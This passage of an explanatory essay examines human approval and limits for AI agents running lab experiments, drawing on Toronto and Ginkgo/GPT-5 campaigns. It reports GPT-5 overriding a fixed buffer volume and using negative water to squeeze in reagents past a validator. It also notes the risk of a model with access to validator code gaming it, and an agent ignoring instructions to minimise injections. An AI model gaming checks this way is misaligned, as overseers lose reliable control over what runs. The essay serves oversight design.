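If she reviews only exceptions, she also relies on the software to flag the right mixtures. If it flags more than about 1.5% of them, she will spend longer on exceptions than she would have spent reviewing every plate. If an AI reviewer flagged 5%, she would spend about 377 hours, including the initial review.

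A laboratory can combine these levels. The chemist might approve the campaign once, and then approve only irreversible steps and plates that use a pair of reagents for the first time. Haibo Chen's proposed safety plan for AutoDNA, in which a person must explicitly authorise certain steps, would combine levels in this way.

### How well people review AI proposals

Time spent reviewing proposals is useful only if the reviewer would notice a bad one. Most of the recent evidence on this is about people who supervise coding agents, which ask for permission before they run a command.

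Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test, a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

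Anthropic was arguing for automatic review, and the testers were working in a test environment where a mistake would cost them nothing. A chemist would probably take more care in her own laboratory. But the figures also raise a problem for exceptions-only approval. The automatic reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%. (They might have done better if those 116 were the only prompts they had seen.)

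People may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approval rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, but they consider the drop in comments a sign that people were inspecting the code less.

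Experience with agents doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on tasks, some of which had a silent defect. They resolved the defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People who said they often delegated long tasks to AI did no better than the others.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that a person who approves a campaign or a well-designed plate may engage with it more than one who approves hundreds of separate mixtures, though it doesn't show that users rejected the right plans.

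Standing rules also reduce the number of requests, but they can work badly if people use them to postpone decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the task required. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

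Another group first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. (Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.) If the chemist already knows she would never permit a pair of reagents, she should forbid it in advance rather than wait for an approval request.

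Sending a reviewer more requests can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. By the 50th request, the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions. When the software sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64% of actions, 42% got through, which would still be alarming in a laboratory. The result follows from fatigue that Turan assumed rather than measured in people, so a laboratory can't use it to decide how many plates a chemist can safely review in a day.

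There is less evidence from chemistry, but it is more directly relevant. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. The system relies mainly on prompt instructions to keep its language models within the robot's limits, so a person checks each procedure before it runs.

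*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that an expert systems engineer greatly improved the procedures but overlooked some errors: missing stir-rate commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. The procedures were less accurate when non-experts answered the system's questions than when the system made the choices itself. A laboratory that sends approval requests to whoever is on duty could therefore do worse than one that sends none.

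### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can make an informed decision only if the request shows what will happen in the laboratory. A chemist who sees only "Run plate_17.py?" can't judge the risk, because the file contains the steps that could be hazardous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same problem with agents that work with people's files. It examined 290 reports and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. In 80, people had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts.

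For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions about an agent's actions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where the agent was running. The study recommends making it clearer whether an action can be reversed. The table applies these ideas to an invented plate from the chemist's campaign.

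| What she needs to know | What the request could show |
|---|---|
| What will happen | 62 mixtures, each of at most 80 microlitres, heated at 40 °C for 20 minutes |
| What is new | Four mixtures contain a pair of reagents not used before in this campaign |
| The worst likely result | The new pair could warm the mixture by another 15 °C |
| What nobody can undo | The reaction, once the robot has mixed the liquids |
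| What the software didn't check | Reactions that need three or more reagents |
| What happened last time | The hottest well reached 41 °C at a setting of 40 °C |

With this request, she could spend most of her 15 minutes on the four new mixtures. She would have almost four minutes for each, compared with less than 15 seconds if she divided her time equally among all 62.

The last row matters because software can confirm a setting that has had no effect. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory who worked with a team of AI agents that chose where to aim an X-ray beam at a sample. The lead agent confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was 0.01 millimetres, and a reviewer who had seen only the settings would have approved them. The scientist noticed on a plot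 that the measured positions still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and another agent then found and corrected the fault.

The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including the wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. Across three experiments, 59% to 68% of corrections involved more than one participant in making, finding or fixing the error. These figures come from one scientist at one facility, and AI models did most of the error classification. The figures still suggest that people and agents notice different things, and that the scientist was most useful when judging whether results made physical sense.

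A clearer display doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A laboratory that adopts a request like the one above should therefore check whether its reviewers catch more mistakes, not just whether they like it.

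The reviewer also needs more choices than "approve" and "deny". Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the chemist refuses a plate because of the new pair of reagents, the software should ask whether to forbid the pair from then on. Otherwise the agent may put the same pair on the next plate. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the reviewer may just be tired of the requests.

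If approval becomes a formality, the laboratory is in practice more autonomous than its policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also suggests inserting seriously flawed proposals, which the software blocks even if the reviewer approves them. If the chemist spends four seconds on each of 480 plates and approves them all unchanged, her approvals provide very little evidence about the plates.

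### One approval for a whole campaign in Toronto

The Toronto campaign run by Liu and colleagues shows what happens after a researcher approves a campaign once and leaves the agent to work. The aim was to find which oxidant best turns p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into an azo dye. The agent proposed 24 reactions to test six oxidant systems at four strengths each, and added four controls. Chemists reviewed the design, prepared the 28-well plate by hand, let the reactions run for 16 hours and stopped them chemically.

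The agent measured the results of the reactions. It chose which well's contents to inject into an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components, interpreted the result, and then chose the next well. Because the reactions were already over, the worst mistake it was permitted to make would have wasted some sample and instrument time. A single approval was therefore relatively easy to justify for this campaign.

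The researcher had two separate controls. First, the researcher could approve or deny a card on which the agent had drafted the campaign's limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, a budget of 20 injections and the wells it could use. Second, a switch let the agent act on the instrument by itself, and the researcher could turn it off at any time.

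The budget covered only injections made as part of a campaign. With the switch on, the agent could also submit single injections outside a campaign, and it submitted 11 before the researcher approved the limits. The instrument also ran one solvent blank during method development. The campaign used 20 injections, so the instrument ran 32 in total. Anyone who wanted to limit total use of the instrument would have needed a separate limit on all injections.

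In the main campaign room, the agent made 465 tool calls, including file reads, data analysis and injection requests. The software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not enabled execution | 1 | An injection without permission |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions competing for it |
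| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | A runaway loop |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Paying twice for one measurement |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

The first refusal is the best evidence that the researcher had real control. When the software blocked the injection, the agent posted its request in the project room and waited for the researcher to enable execution. The other 11 refusals mainly kept the work orderly.

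None of the refusals involved a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an injection beyond the budget. The agent stayed within those limits, so the campaign did not test whether the software would enforce them.

The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If every injection had needed approval, the instrument would soon have run out of approved work. But all 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, so this period tested the agent's reliability much more than it tested the checks.

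The scientific results held up well. Potassium permanganate produced far more dye than any other oxidant, and three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product. The agent also flagged two wells where the sample transfer had probably failed.

### The budget change that bypassed approval

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new budget went straight into the campaign record without going through the approval step.

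The researcher wanted this change, and nothing suggests it was a bad decision, but the procedure was at fault. The approval card protected the limits only until somebody needed to change them. The software checks each request against the campaign's recorded limits, so it would have enforced the new budget as strictly as the old one.

The agent didn't need the extra ten injections. It measured the 16 remaining wells and used four more injections on wells it had already tried, which brought the campaign to exactly 20. The instruction to measure every well had a bigger effect, because it kept the agent from choosing which wells to skip. The campaign therefore couldn't show how good the agent's choices would be with a limited budget.

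### What the budget did to the search

To test those choices, Liu and colleagues replayed the campaign in 23 simulations with Claude Opus 5. A simulator replaced the instrument and returned the stored measurement for each well the agent selected. The table shows how often the agent identified the best well and the chance that a random selection of the same size would include it.

| Injection budget | Simulated campaigns | Campaigns that identified the best well | Chance with random selection |
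|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 6 | 0 | 4–7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 to 24 | 10 | 10 | 43–86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The agent typically measured the best well at around its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But with a budget of 28, it worked through the plate in sequence, despite instructions to minimise injections, and didn't reach the best well until its 21st injection.

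A larger budget can change how an agent searches as well as for how long. A researcher might add a few injections, assuming the extra margin is harmless, and get a slower, more exhaustive campaign. Liu and colleagues recommend that an expert set the budget deliberately and state whether finding the best condition quickly or measuring the whole plate matters more. Only one simulated campaign had a budget of 28, so they ask for repeats before anyone relies on the finding that budget affects search behavior.

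The replays also don't show whether the agent was better than simpler methods. Random selection is easy to beat on a plate where each row contains one oxidant system at increasing strength, and Bayesian optimisation could have used that pattern too. All the results come from one plate and one model, with a single reaction for each condition.

The physical campaign did not test the most important safety controls. Nobody used the emergency stop, which blocks new submissions but lets an injection already under way finish, so a drill would be needed to check whether it works in practice. Because the automatic checks did not cover chemical hazards, the chemists who reviewed the design and prepared the plate had to judge those hazards themselves.

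As a next step, Liu and colleagues plan to have the agent choose a new reaction and a person or machine prepare it. In Toronto, the researcher approved a list of wells whose contents were already known. If the agent also decides what goes into the wells, the researcher could no longer tell from the same list which reactions they had approved.

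## Changing the limits during a campaign

In a six-month campaign at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston, GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, decided what went into the wells. People set its limits at the start and changed them several times. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes most of these changes, so readers can see how the limits loosened and judge whether the reasons were good.

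### What people fixed at the start

The campaign aimed to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. Staff break cells open to get lysate, a liquid containing the cells' protein-making machinery. They then add DNA encoding the protein they want and salts, sugars, amino acids and other reagents. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can quickly measure how much each mixture has made.

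In an interview for *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty said that people set the "overall scientific objective and experimental guardrails" and left the details of each design to GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the instruments. Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 out of that work because they wanted it to explore mixtures rather than debug robot code.

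GPT-5 had to fill in a structured description of a 384-well plate. Each plate had room for 78 mixtures in four copies each, and the other 72 wells held standards and controls. A validator then checked the layout, the controls, the number of copies, and whether each reagent was in stock and its volume allowed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that this stopped "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but can't be carried out by a robot. Some designs failed these checks, so staff had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

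People also chose the DNA, which was probably the most important limit for preventing misuse. The mixture could make only the protein its DNA encoded, no matter how GPT-5 varied the salts and sugars. Letting GPT-5 choose the DNA as well would have been a much bigger change than any the staff made. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that the paper names no concrete biosecurity measures. OpenAI's announcement refers only to the company's general framework for assessing dangerous capabilities.

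GPT-5 designed 480 plates, which tested 29,527 different mixtures. (The counts for the separate rounds add up to only 28,008, and Smith and colleagues don't explain the difference.) The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous best, which Michael Jewett's laboratory had published in 2025.

### Eight changes in six months

The campaign had six rounds, numbered Step 0 to Step 5. The table lists the main changes and the reasons Smith and colleagues give for them.

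| When | What changed | Who decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Several stock solutions | Staff, after GPT-5 criticised inconsistent results | More accurate dispensing and fewer solids in the liquids |
| After Step 1 | More reagents, for use from Step 2 or 3 | GPT-5 suggested and ranked them, and staff bought those on sale | They might lower the cost |
| After Step 2 | The DNA design and the way staff prepared lysate | Staff | More protein from each reaction |
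| Step 3 | Internet access, a computer, analysis software, the Jewett laboratory's paper and more data | Staff | The extra data might be useful |
| Step 3 | Access to the validator's code | Staff | It let them return more data to GPT-5 |
| Steps 3 and 4 | No scoring of designs | Staff | None |
| Step 5 | Scoring against a rubric that experts had written | Staff | More thorough analysis and more varied mixtures |
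| After a flawed plate | A stricter volume check | Staff | To prevent a repeat |

The new reagents did the most to widen the range of possible experiments. GPT-5 wrote notebook entries about its results and often suggested reagents that weren't on its list. It made so many suggestions that staff asked it to analyse and rank them. It produced a list of 20 entries, some combining several substances, with reasons and concentrations to try. Staff bought the reagents that were commercially available, which excluded most of the enzymes. GPT-5 used the additions sparingly in Step 2 and more often in Step 3.

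Shetty told Buntz that the team "took the gloves off" when it gave GPT-5 internet access and extra data. The data included raw measurements, reagent batch numbers, dispensing errors and the actual incubation times, which could be longer than planned when the laboratory was busy. GPT-5 then had more information, but the robots still accepted only the same kind of plate.

A model that can read the validator's code should submit fewer designs that the validator will refuse. But if it can also test designs privately as often as it likes, it may find one that satisfies the code but not the purpose of the rule. This could happen without any intention to cheat, because the model keeps adjusting a design until it passes. The laboratory should at least check the final design with its own copy of the validator, which the model can't edit.

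Dropping the scoring had less effect on what GPT-5 could do. In Steps 0 to 2, another language model criticised each design in the role of a senior scientist, and staff used its scores to choose among designs that had already passed the validator. In Steps 3 and 4 they stopped using scores, but this didn't permit any experiment that the validator would previously have refused. Staff had reason to doubt that the scoring helped, because some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores and costs kept falling without it.

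The same argument would be much weaker for dropping a safety check, because the 110 plates in Steps 3 and 4 are far too few to show that serious accidents are rare.

Even the new stock solutions could affect the limits. After GPT-5 detected variation of more than 40% in the results of identical mixtures on the same plate, staff diluted some of the stocks so that the robot could dispense them more accurately. The typical variation fell to 17%, but dilution also lowered the highest concentration that GPT-5 could reach with a given volume.

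A stronger stock solution raises the maximum concentration of a reagent even if the written volume limit stays the same. Suppose the rules allow 2 microlitres of a reagent in a 20-microlitre mixture. If a technician prepares the stock at 2 moles per litre instead of 1, the maximum final concentration rises from 0.1 to 0.2 moles per litre. Ginkgo's validator included the stock concentrations, so it was possible to detect such a change. A laboratory that records only volumes could double a concentration without anybody noticing.

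### What the wider limits achieved

All six top recipes contain the added reagents potassium phosphate and nucleoside monophosphates, which are cheap substitutes for the usual building blocks of RNA. GPT-5 had suggested both before staff gave it the paper from the Jewett laboratory, which had also used them. A team that refused every suggestion from the model would have excluded useful ingredients.

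The biggest improvement came in Step 3, when GPT-5 gained tools, data and the rival paper. The new DNA design and better lysate arrived at the same time, so The Decoder concludes that the gains are difficult to attribute to any one change. Buntz quotes Jewett calling the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own. Jewett also said it was difficult to know how much his laboratory's published work had helped GPT-5.

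Comparing mixtures within a single round doesn't solve the problem. In Step 5, mixtures with adenosine, another of GPT-5's suggestions, made a median of 0.279 grams of protein per litre, compared with 0.138 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures got adenosine and may have added it mostly to recipes that were already promising.

Some of the saving probably came from amounts that people had fixed. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the cost of the Jewett laboratory's recipe, which contains 30% lysate. Ginkgo's standard procedure used 25% lysate and about 40% less DNA. The published prices and yields imply that the best new mixture cost about $1,283 per litre instead of $1,676. About $329 of the $393 difference came from lysate and DNA, and only $64 from the reagents that GPT-5 could vary. GPT-5's choices may still explain why its recipes made more protein with less of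 the expensive ingredients, but better lysate could also explain part of that.

A laboratory can learn more by making one change at a time and rerunning some earlier mixtures after each change. For example, one plate could test the 78 best mixtures from the previous round with the new DNA and lysate. Making changes separately also helps with safety, because if an accident follows five simultaneous changes, staff may not know which one to reverse.

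### Two flawed plates

Each well was supposed to contain 20 microlitres: 5 of lysate, 2 of DNA, 2 of a base buffer and 11 for everything GPT-5 could vary. In one design, GPT-5 overrode the required 2 microlitres of buffer to make room for more reagents. The design appeared to stay within 20 microlitres, but the actual mixtures exceeded that volume.

OpenAI's Joy Jiao gave a slightly different account in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. When the team gave GPT-5 new reagents, Jiao said, it "tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could" and set the amount of water to a negative number.

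In both accounts, the calculated total is correct but the actual volume in the well is wrong. The table below gives all volumes in microlitres and uses an invented figure of 13 for GPT-5's proposed reagents.

| Ingredient | Valid design | Buffer removed on paper | Negative water | What the robot adds in either faulty case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lysate | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DNA | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Base buffer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
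| Other reagents | 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Water | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 22 |

The robot adds the buffer in both cases because a separate dispenser puts 2 microlitres into every well, whatever the design specifies. The robot can't dispense a negative volume of water. A validator that checks only the total would accept all three designs. To catch the faulty ones, it must also check that the buffer is exactly 2 microlitres and that no volume is negative.

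Even an ordinary recipe left little room in the well for more reagent. The sample mixture in Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, the published code for the validator, combines 16 reagents with 0.6 microlitres of water to make exactly 11 microlitres. Adding one more microlitre of any reagent would require −0.4 microlitres of water, unless GPT-5 used less of something else. So when staff lengthened the reagent list without increasing the volume allowed in each well, they relied more heavily on a check that had a gap in it.

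The overfilled wells posed no obvious danger, since each had room for the 60 microlitres the robot later added for the measurement. An extra 2 microlitres would dilute the lysate and DNA by about 9%, which could spoil a comparison between recipes. In a sealed vessel that gets hot, though, the same arithmetic error could leave too little room for the liquid to expand.

The accounts also differ on when people noticed the problem. Smith and colleagues write that they discovered both flawed plates after running them. According to Scientific American, the laboratory's technicians saw the problem first and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. If so, they knowingly made an exception, which may have been sensible, rather than missing a bad design. Either way, staff then updated the validator to prevent the same error, so they didn't have to rely on somebody spotting it.

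A bug in code that GPT-5 had written caused the other flawed plate. The code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so the wells received only glucose and ribose and produced no protein.

A maximum volume can't catch this kind of mistake because the amounts are too small. A rule requiring certain essential ingredients in every mixture might have caught it. But GPT-5 was also testing cheaper substitutes for some of those ingredients, so a strict rule could have blocked useful experiments. A warning that sends such plates to a person would be better. The only validator correction Smith and colleagues mention is for the overfilled plate.

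They conclude from these two cases that fewer than 1% of the designs were flawed and that the system worked "remarkably well". All of them work or have worked for Ginkgo or OpenAI, which funded the study. The figure is a fair count of the serious errors that people found on plates the validator had passed, but it excludes designs the validator refused and errors nobody noticed. Slightly too much salt is harder to notice than an error that stops a plate from making any protein, because the result looks like an ordinary disappointing one. Even if there were only two errors, 480 plates is a small enough sample that the long-run rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

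### Expansion and erosion

People expand a limit when they decide to widen it, know what the change permits and record their decision. A limit erodes when the range of experiments grows without such a decision. For example, a chemist expands the limit by reviewing a reagent and adding it to the list, but the limit erodes if someone leaves the same reagent on the robot after a test and the software starts using it.

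Ginkgo's new reagents mostly expanded the limits. Staff collected suggestions, considered them between rounds and added specific substances to the list that the validator checked. The known additions are fairly mild biochemicals and the wells were tiny, so a cautious reviewer could reasonably have approved them.

However, the only criterion that Smith and colleagues give for choosing among the suggestions is whether a reagent was commercially available. A commercially available reagent can still be dangerous to mix with the others, as bleach is with acidic toilet cleaner. Ginkgo may well have reviewed the hazards routinely, but a reader can't tell whether anybody considered the new combinations, which multiply quickly as a list grows. It is also unclear who chose the reagents. The paper lists which of its 52 authors wrote the validator and prepared the stock solutions, but attributes the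 choice of reagents only to "we".

The simplest way for limits to erode is through unrecorded changes. In Liu and colleagues' Toronto campaign, the larger injection budget bypassed the approval step but at least appeared in the campaign record. A stronger stock solution or an edited settings file might leave no trace. If the lab records with every experiment the version number of the limits that applied to it, a reviewer can at least find out which experiments ran after a change. For this to work for stock solutions, each version has to include their concentrations as well as the permitted volumes.

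Exceptions can also become defaults. Running one overfilled plate may be more sensible than throwing away the ingredients, but if technicians ran every overfilled plate, the real limit would be 22 microlitres while the document still listed 20. The next exception might then be 23, which would look like a small increase from 22. If the chemist with 20 reagents approved seven successive 10% increases to her 80-microlitre cap, the cap would reach about 156 microlitres. Each request should therefore show the original limit as well as the current one, and a second request for the same exception should go through the full amendment procedure.

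Shortcuts for testing can cause the same problem. The instructions for Ginkgo's published validator mention an option called "skip_validation", which allows a small example with a single mixture. Such options are normal in programming, and nothing suggests anybody used this one to run a plate. But somebody could easily leave one on after a test, so the system that controls the real instruments shouldn't have it.

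Oversight can also weaken in a way that is harder to recognise, when people review a change but rely on the AI's own case for it. GPT-5 suggested the reagents, explained why they might help and ranked them. Using its ranking to decide what to buy was reasonable, because a mistake would mostly waste money. But the ranking left out nicotinamide, which GPT-5 later tried and which appears in all six of the best mixtures.

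The same ranking would be a poor basis for judging hazards, because it lists the most promising substances first, with an argument for each one. The AI may also have overlooked a danger, in which case its explanation won't mention that danger. The reviewer should look up the hazards in an independent source before reading the AI's reasons. They should also write down the worst result they expect, so that others can later check whether they considered the right danger.

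### An amendment procedure

Factories that handle dangerous chemicals face the same problem, and regulators have written rules for it. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, requires companies to document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and composition, and to evaluate what could happen outside them. DOE (2004), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, reproduces the part of the regulation that covers changes. Before making a change, a company must consider:

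- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long it is needed
- who must authorise it

"Replacements in kind" are exempt. A new bottle of the same reagent at the same concentration would qualify, but a stronger stock solution would not. The regulation was written for industrial processes, and much of its paperwork would be excessive for a few microlitres of salt solution, but the five questions are still useful in a laboratory.

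Drug manufacturers use a related idea to decide what counts as a change. Process Development Forum quotes an international guideline that defines a "design space" as the combinations of materials and process settings that a manufacturer has shown will provide "assurance of quality". Working inside that space doesn't count as a change. Similarly, a proposer needs no amendment to choose another experiment from its candidate space. But staying inside the limits gives less reassurance in a laboratory than in drug manufacturing, because most of the experiments in a candidate space are untested.

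The drug manufacturing rules are also useful when variables affect each other. *EMA´s Questions and Answers relating to Flexibility in Manufacturing Conditions*, which covers European Medicines Agency guidance, advises that manufacturers should treat two settings together if the acceptable range for one depends on the other. Temperature and reagents interact like this, so a person who approves a temperature on its own doesn't know enough about which experiments they are allowing.

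Suppose the chemist's agent finds that yields rise with temperature and asks to heat mixtures to 50 °C. The chemist could grant the request for every mixture or only for one named set of four reagents. The table compares these options with adding one new reagent at the existing temperatures. The comparison assumes that all her other rules stay the same and that the new reagent is compatible with the others.

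| Amendment | Experiments added | Pairs of reagents to review |
|---|---|---|
| Allow 50 °C for every permitted mixture | 235,200 | 180 |
| Add one new reagent at 30 or 40 °C | 134,400 | 20 |
| Allow 50 °C for one named set of four reagents | 70 | 6 |

Raising the temperature limit for every mixture creates the most work, even though it changes only one number and introduces no new substance. She judged the 180 permitted pairs assuming the heater would never go above 40 °C, and many reactions run about twice as fast when the temperature rises by 10 °C, so she would have to review every pair again. If she raises the limit for only one named set of four reagents, she has six pairs to review and can also consider what all four do together. If the hotter mixtures work well, the agent can request more.

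Her amendment could look like this:

| Part | What she records |
|---|---|
| Reason | Yields from these four reagents rose between 30 and 40 °C, and the agent expects a further rise at 50 °C |
| Fresh review | Six pairs and the full mixture, all at 50 °C, with the worst result she expects |
| Approver | Her name, and the sources she checked apart from the agent's explanation |
| Expiry | After 20 experiments or 14 days, whichever comes first |
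| Way back | The validator restores the 40 °C limit at expiry, or earlier if any mixture goes above 60 °C |

The reason for changing a limit should be specific enough that experiments could show it to be wrong, because a vague reason such as "to improve the search" would justify almost any extension. If an amendment allows experiments at 50 °C because they are expected to improve yields, and yields are no better after 20 experiments, there is no case for renewing it.

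The approver should be a person who understands the chemistry and the equipment. For a change that could seriously injure somebody, a second person who doesn't depend on the campaign's success should also agree. The old limit stays in force while they decide. A request that nobody answers should expire without taking effect, so that the limits don't widen just because the approvers were busy.

The validator should enforce the expiry date, since people forget to reverse temporary changes. A limit on the number of experiments is also useful, because a fast laboratory could run hundreds in 14 days. If the chemist wants to renew the amendment, she should look at the results so far and compare the new limit with the original one, not just with last month's.

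Restoring an old limit takes more than changing the number in the software. Plates that the agent designed under the wider limit may still be queued, so the validator needs to check each plate again just before it runs. The new reagent may still be on the robot, and some of it may be in the waste bottle. An optimiser will also keep the results from the hotter mixtures and may still favour those mixtures, which is harmless as long as a hard constraint excludes them.

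Some changes can't be undone. Ginkgo's staff could have turned off GPT-5's internet access after Step 3, but notes it had already written would still contain what it had learned from the Jewett laboratory's paper. An expiry date gives little protection when an amendment provides information, so reviewers have to be more careful before approving it.

Tightening a limit should be easier than widening it. EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* applies this principle to drug manufacturing. In one of its examples, a manufacturer must make a "moderate" notification to widen a range of 5 to 200 micrometres, but only a "low" one to tighten it. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, both categories fall between changes that need approval in advance and changes that need no report. In a laboratory, anyone who sees a problem could be allowed to tighten a limit immediately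 and explain afterwards, though the tighter limit should normally apply from the next experiment, because restricting a pump halfway through a cooling step could cause an accident.

An amendment should also apply to only one campaign. If a shared laboratory loosens a rule for one customer by editing the validator that everyone uses, it also loosens the rule for customers whose experiments nobody considered. Ginkgo opened a shared cloud laboratory in March 2026 where, according to Scientific American, researchers anywhere can submit experiments from $39 per run.

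The procedure takes time, but limits change much less often than experiments do. If a reviewer had spent a full working day on each of the eight changes in the Ginkgo campaign, the total would have been 64 hours, about half the 120 hours needed to approve every plate. This comparison depends on the number of requests staying small. GPT-5 suggested more reagents than people could easily handle, so staff considered the suggestions together between rounds. A laboratory with a more persistent agent could read only a fixed number of requests per round. It might miss some good ideas, but the existing limits would stay in place.

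## Testing whether the limits hold and finding what they miss

During the Toronto campaign, the agent never requested a forbidden well and nobody pressed the emergency stop, so the researchers didn't learn whether either control would have worked. A laboratory can test its controls by deliberately breaking its own rules with harmless materials. A benchmark such as LabSafety Bench can't replace these tests, because it evaluates language models rather than the software a particular laboratory uses to block requests.

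### Breaking each rule with water

The chemist with 20 reagents can load the robot with bottles of dyed water, tell the software that they contain her reagents, and submit proposals that each break one rule. If a check fails, the robot only mixes or heats water. She should submit the proposals through the agent's account, since an administrator's requests might skip some of the checks.

| Rule | Harmless proposal that breaks it | Correct response |
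|---|---|---|
| Ten forbidden pairs of reagents | A mixture containing each pair in turn | Refuse |
| At most 80 microlitres in a well | Two separate additions of 45 microlitres to one well | Refuse |
| Heater at 30 or 40 °C | Water heated to 50 °C | Refuse |
| Listed reagents only | A reagent with an invented name | Refuse |
| Approval for new pairs | A plate with a new pair and no approval | Wait |
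| Expiry of an amendment | The 21st experiment under an amendment that allows 20 | Refuse |

The tester should also submit proposals that obey every rule, because otherwise a validator that refuses everything would get a perfect score. *ChemTriage* (2026) measured both kinds of error in AI systems that review written synthesis plans. The ChemTriage system approved one of 33 plans with confirmed conflicts and wrongly rejected none of 67 others. A rival workflow, ChemConsensus, approved five of 29 and wrongly rejected 17 of 57. Human auditors later corrected the group of cases that included ChemTriage's one bad approval, so somebody should also check the reference answers used for scoring.

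ChemConsensus also returned a final decision on only 86 of 102 requests, mainly because the services that supplied its language models failed partway through. A validator that depends on such a reviewer has to treat a missing decision as a refusal. The chemist can test this by disconnecting the reviewer and submitting a plate.

Fixed rules allow a much more thorough test. Of the 18,168,750 possible four-reagent experiments, the chemist's rules permit 470,400. A validator that checks 1,000 proposals a second could go through the whole list in about five hours with the instruments disconnected. If it accepts any number other than 470,400, the software doesn't match the written rules. (The right total could still hide two errors that cancel out, so she should compare the lists too.)

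Even this test leaves out requests that aren't on the list, such as a heater setting of 400 °C or a negative volume of water like the one in Jiao's account of the overfilled GPT-5 plate. She has to think of those herself or ask a colleague who didn't write the rules to suggest some.

### Rehearsing the stop and tracing the changes

An emergency stop can affect each machine differently. The chemist could press the button while the robot is dispensing water, while the heater is on and while a plate is in the measuring instrument, and time how long each machine takes to reach a safe state. The safe state for a stirrer or a cooling pump may be to keep running. She should also check that the system doesn't start on waiting plates by itself when somebody switches it back on.

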